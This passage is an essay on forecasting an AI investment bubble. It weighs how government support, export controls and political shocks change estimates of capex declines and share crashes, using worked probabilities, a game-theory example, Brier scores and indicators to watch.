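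Goldman Sachs based its October 2025 view on the large technology companies' strong cash flow, and on valuations and deal volumes that were still modest compared with earlier bubbles. Its analysts also warned that the companies were becoming more dependent on debt. Borrowing has increased a great deal since then, so this is the most dated of the seven assessments.

### Adding policy to the existing models

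Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They think prices look most excessive for highly valued private developers, barely profitable application companies and speculative data centres, while the leading chipmakers have real profits behind them. They also propose a statistical model of the chance that a company's shares will fall by more than a chosen amount. The main inputs are:

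- the gap between the share price and an estimate of fundamental value
- two tests for runaway price growth
- a measure of hype
- the risk that capital spending won't pay for itself.

No input measures government policy, which Wang and Chen admit is "central but hard to model".

Bubble forecasts could account for at least part of governments' influence. A researcher could record how much of each company's revenue depends on export licences or government contracts, then test whether the share prices of more exposed companies fell further after policy announcements. Nvidia, for example, used to earn a far larger share of its revenue in China than many software companies did, and a forecasting model could use such differences. This method would work best for export controls, which the United States has changed many times since 2022. It would be of little use for predicting rescues, because the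 US government has never had to decide whether to pay the debts of a large AI company.

Matsuoka comes closest to including governments in a forecast. He gives probabilities to five scenarios for the industry up to 2030, including a crash caused by AI becoming a cheap commodity (25%) and a geopolitical split (12%). His main test is whether customers can pay for the data centres that companies have announced. He thinks this requires AI use, measured in tokens, to roughly double every year for four years, a sixteenfold increase.

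State-owned research computers don't have to pass this test, because public budgets pay for them regardless of what they earn. Matsuoka points out that they still add to supply and can lower the prices private owners charge. He therefore includes governments as buyers and competitors, but none of his scenarios is a government rescue of private owners. His probabilities also add up to 100%, which rules out a crash and a split happening together, although a crisis over Taiwan could easily cause both.

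### Is a price still a bubble if the state will pay?

Adding governments to a forecast also changes what counts as a bubble. Wang and Chen measure excess as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of estimated fundamental value. Suppose an investment in an AI company costs $100, but expected payments from customers justify only $80. The excess is ln(100/80), or 0.22. If investors can also expect government help worth $15 on average, the fundamental value rises to $95 and the excess falls to 0.05, although the company's business has not improved.

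The right figure depends on what the government would actually do. If its help is worth $15, buyers have overpaid by $5 and taxpayers will bear much of the loss. If no help would come, buyers have overpaid by $20. The answer can also differ between investors in the same company. Fannie Mae's bondholders were right to expect a rescue, but its shareholders lost almost everything.

A forecaster could avoid this confusion by publishing two values, one with expected state help and one without. Readers who disagree about how much governments will help could then still agree on the value without that help.

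### Will political support last?

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *Maybe there is no AI bubble* that political support could sustain AI even if consumer demand doesn't. He thinks AI is unlikely to recover its costs as a consumer product but suits authoritarian governments, because it can search almost any written or spoken communication. Governments might therefore bail out the industry to protect their own power. He compares AI to the car, which many people in central Europe hated until the 1930s. Political and industrial leaders built highways, offered tax incentives and removed the alternatives until it was almost impossible to live without a car.

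The commercial part of this argument is weaker now than when Kayser-Bril made it in March 2026, because the leading developers' revenue has grown greatly since then. Cars are also a poor precedent for an unprofitable technology, since drivers paid for them.

Surveillance would also use much less computing than companies are building. If a government ran every word that 340 million people say or write through a language model, at 20,000 words per person per day, it would process about 9 trillion tokens a day, less than 7% of the 140 trillion that China was using daily in March. Analysing video would add a good deal to this. But a government that mainly wanted to watch its citizens could wait for a crash and buy the computers cheaply, which would not help the original investors.

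In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Leicht fears that political support could disappear when AI companies need it most. Governments have relaxed energy and licensing rules for AI companies, bought their products and helped to arrange large deals abroad. Leicht thinks they did so because politicians believe AI is extremely important. If a disappointing model or a fall in share prices weakened that belief, politicians would offer less help, investors would worry about regulation, and share prices would fall further.

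Political support has since weakened in some places, though for a different reason. New York and Texas have restricted new data centres even though AI models have improved enormously since GPT-5. Voters can evidently turn against AI because of electricity bills, however capable it becomes. But falling share prices can also lead a politician to do more, as when Trump intervened at Nvidia while its shares were collapsing. Nobody knows how he would react to a year of poor AI revenue.

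Leicht also notes that some investments can succeed only if others fail. The UAE hopes to run AI models for customers around the world, while many other governments want data centres at home so that they don't depend on countries like the UAE. Investors are currently paying for both. A forecaster who counts every government plan as support for the boom will therefore overstate the total support, because one country's new data centres may take customers from another's.

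He doesn't expect a burst bubble to stop AI progress. He argues that the leading developers depend less on any one scenario than other AI companies do, and that most of the money for the next few years of building is already committed.

ORF Middle East argues that the United States must sustain the bubble until the economy catches up, because a collapse would let China become the leading technological power. Even if Washington should do this, the argument gives little reason to think that Washington will find the money. One of ORF's proposals is to control the release of breakthroughs that might make existing data centres obsolete. That could protect investors for a while, but China would be unlikely to hold back its own breakthroughs, so the United States could lose the lead the policy was meant to protect.

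### Why rivals keep spending without the state

Goswami explains the boom without relying on government support. He compares it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. He argues that a large technology company only loses money if it spends too much on AI, while falling behind could threaten its existence. Every company therefore spends heavily, even though they might all earn more if they all spent less.

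The table gives one company's yearly result in an invented example with two identical rivals.

| | Rival spends moderately | Rival spends heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Company spends moderately** | $10 billion profit | $20 billion loss |
| **Company spends heavily** | $15 billion profit | $4 billion profit |

Each company earns more by spending heavily, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend heavily and earn $4 billion each, although they could have earned $10 billion each if both had held back. A government subsidy would raise their profits but wouldn't change their decisions.

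Now suppose revenue disappoints, and each company loses $25 billion if both spend heavily. If its rival spends heavily, a company would then lose less by cutting back, because falling behind costs it $20 billion. A $6 billion subsidy for heavy spenders would reduce their loss to $19 billion and keep both building. A $3 billion subsidy would leave the loss at $22 billion, so it would not stop a company from cutting back. In this example, state support changes what companies do only if they would otherwise cut back and the subsidy exceeds the $5 billion difference between the two losses.

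The example probably overstates how reluctant companies would be to cut spending. If AI earned less than everyone hoped, companies would also lose less by falling behind, so they would cut back sooner. Developers that rely on outside investors may have no choice, because those investors can stop funding them.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance that AI capex will halve by the end of 2028. The probabilities below are only illustrations, chosen to show how the calculation works:

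- There is a 40% chance that revenue disappoints.
- If it does, and the state gives no large-scale support, companies halve their capex with a probability of 70%.
- If revenue disappoints and the state does give such support, the probability is 30%.
- When revenue disappoints, there is a 30% chance of that support.

A forecaster who leaves governments out gets

0.4 × 0.7 = 28%

Including possible support gives

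0.4 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 23.2%

Politics can also cut investment when revenue is fine, for example through a blockade of Taiwan or severe limits on data centres. If this halves capex in 5% of the cases where revenue doesn't disappoint, it adds 3 percentage points (0.6 × 0.05) to the probability of a halving. The total is then 26.2%, close to the forecaster's starting estimate. If the figure were 8% instead of 5%, the added risk would fully offset the reduction from government support.

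A fall in share prices needs a separate forecast from a fall in capex. Suppose that revenue has a 40% chance of disappointing, and that disappointing revenue has an 80% chance of causing a share crash whatever the state does. The chance of a crash from this cause is then 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Nvidia shareholders could therefore lose heavily even if state support keeps data-centre builders busy.

The assumption that the state can't prevent a share crash may seem too strict. Nvidia's shares fell by a third between 9 November and the weekend when Trump intervened (Condon, *Nvidia's comeback bet*, 2026). On the Monday of Huang's return, they closed 31.5% higher, their biggest daily gain since 2003, and the Nasdaq Composite index rose 6.5% (Xinhua, *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns*, 2026).

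The effect soon weakened. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by Wednesday's close, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was nearly 12% below its level before Huang left. Nvidia's shares fell another 3.9% that day. Investors still doubted that AI spending would pay off, and new inflation figures had made a rise in interest rates more likely. This episode suggests that official encouragement can't replace revenue for long, but it is only one case, and the Federal Reserve could do more for prices by buying AI companies' bonds than Trump did by calling a board.

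### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The starting point is 26.2%.

| Input | Lower and higher value | Chance that capex halves |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue disappoints | 20% to 60% | 15.6% to 36.8% |
| Capex halves without support | 50% to 90% | 20.6% to 31.8% |
| Capex halves despite support | 10% to 50% | 23.8% to 28.6% |
| The state gives support | 10% to 50% | 29.4% to 23.0% |
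| Politics halves capex when revenue is fine | 0% to 10% | 23.2% to 29.2% |

Revenue matters most, with a range of 21 percentage points, compared with only 6 for the chance of state support. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study AI companies' customers before studying Congress.

Political shocks deserve more attention than their narrow range suggests, because each percentage point added to that input raises the final estimate by 0.6 points, more than for any other input. A forecaster who thinks a Taiwan blockade is fairly likely could reasonably reach a much higher estimate.

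The example probably overstates the effect of state support. Halving this year's $765 billion of capital spending would remove about $383 billion. To replace that by buying computing, the government would have to spend around $93 billion a year for five years, nearly twice the Pentagon's stalled $48.9 billion request for AI. If support cut the chance of a halving only from 70% to 60%, it would lower the final estimate by 1.2 percentage points instead of 4.8.

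Moral hazard could even make a halving more likely, because companies that build more because they expect help also need more revenue. In the example, this effect would cancel the benefit of support if it raised the chance of disappointment from 40% to about 48%.

The claim that states will sustain investment whatever the returns depends on extreme assumptions. Even if support were certain, a 30% chance of a halving after disappointing revenue would still put the total chance of a halving at 15%. That total gets close to zero only if support is certain and almost always sufficient, and politics never does serious harm.

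Ordinary forecasting errors can easily exceed any of these effects. Goswami cites Goldman Sachs's finding that, at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow by about 20%, and it grew by more than 50%. An error of 30 percentage points on this year's planned $720 billion would be $216 billion, more than four times the Pentagon's request. Those analysts needed a better estimate of how much the companies wanted to build, rather than a better theory of government.

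### Why "the state will step in" is hard to disprove

The claim that the state will step in can easily become unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing that could happen would count against it. If AI shares rise, a believer can say that investors are counting on the government. If shares fall and the government does nothing, the believer can say that the fall wasn't yet serious enough. If the government acts and shares fall anyway, the believer can say that they would have fallen further without it. A believer could have used all three explanations during the two weeks of the Nvidia crisis.

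The claim also doesn't define "stepping in," which could mean a phone call to a board, a $50 million grant for a power line or a $700 billion rescue fund. Some government will always do something, so people who want the claim to be right will always find evidence for it.

Sceptics who predict that the bubble will burst but don't say when have the same problem, because they can treat every rise as proof that the bubble is getting bigger.

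A better forecast would include a date, a sum and a condition. For example, one could forecast that if the combined quarterly capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta falls at least 30% below its previous peak before the end of 2028, the US government will sign at least $50 billion of new purchases, loans or guarantees for data centres and AI developers within a year of that fall. Anyone could check this against contracts and company accounts. If capex didn't fall that far in time, the forecast would be void.

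Suppose a believer gives this a probability of 70% and a sceptic gives it 15%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

| | Government signs $50 billion | Government doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Believer (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Sceptic (15%) | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Either of them could be unlucky once, but someone who kept making such forecasts and scored badly would have to reconsider.

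A single outcome could not show whether 28% or 23.2% was the better forecast for a halving of capex. Telling such similar probabilities apart would take hundreds of comparable booms. Testing the assumptions separately is more practical, especially those about how likely government support is and how large it would be.

### What to watch

Several signs would show whether the US government is becoming more willing to pay for AI. The threshold for each sign is a matter of judgement, but it is important to choose it in advance.

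| Sign | Stronger support | Weaker support |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations by 30 September 2027 | Congress provides most of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure | It provides less than $10 billion |
| Guarantees by the end of 2027 | An agency guarantees at least $10 billion of data centre debt | No agency guarantees any |
| Credit spreads after official statements | Risky AI borrowers' spreads fall at least 0.5 points more than those of similar companies | No clear difference |
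| Government revenue in 2027 | A leading developer earns at least 10% of its revenue from Washington | Every leading developer earns less than 2% |

Appropriations are better evidence than budget requests, and signed contracts are better still. Guarantees need separate attention because they add little to the budget at first.

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with the government. Suppose an official hints at a rescue and a risky AI company's spread falls from 6 percentage points to 5.3 over two days, while the spreads of similar companies in other industries fall from 5.9 to 5.7. The AI company's spread has fallen 0.5 points more than theirs. In the earlier example of a one-year loan, that would mean lenders had raised their estimate of the chance of a rescue by about 7.5 percentage points. One such movement could be a coincidence, so researchers should look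 at many statements, including those that rule out a rescue. Spreads should rise after a denial if lenders believe it.

Credit ratings can help forecasts include governments too, because agencies sometimes rate a bank higher when they expect its government to support it. A government's involvement can also worry agencies, as it did with Nvidia. Two days after the company announced Huang's return, S&P Global warned that it might cut Nvidia's AA rating, according to Bomey. S&P was concerned about the board's independence and the company's reliance on one man.

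Company accounts will make revenue from government easier to follow now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and treat the whole federal government as one customer. The government's share could rise because other customers leave, so readers should check the dollar amount as well.

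The same forecast should include signs that politics could reduce investment, such as new state moratoriums, export orders against AI models, refused chip licences and interruptions to shipping around Taiwan. A forecaster should estimate how much capex each would remove and for how long, since a project that moves from Texas to Ohio does not reduce the total by much.
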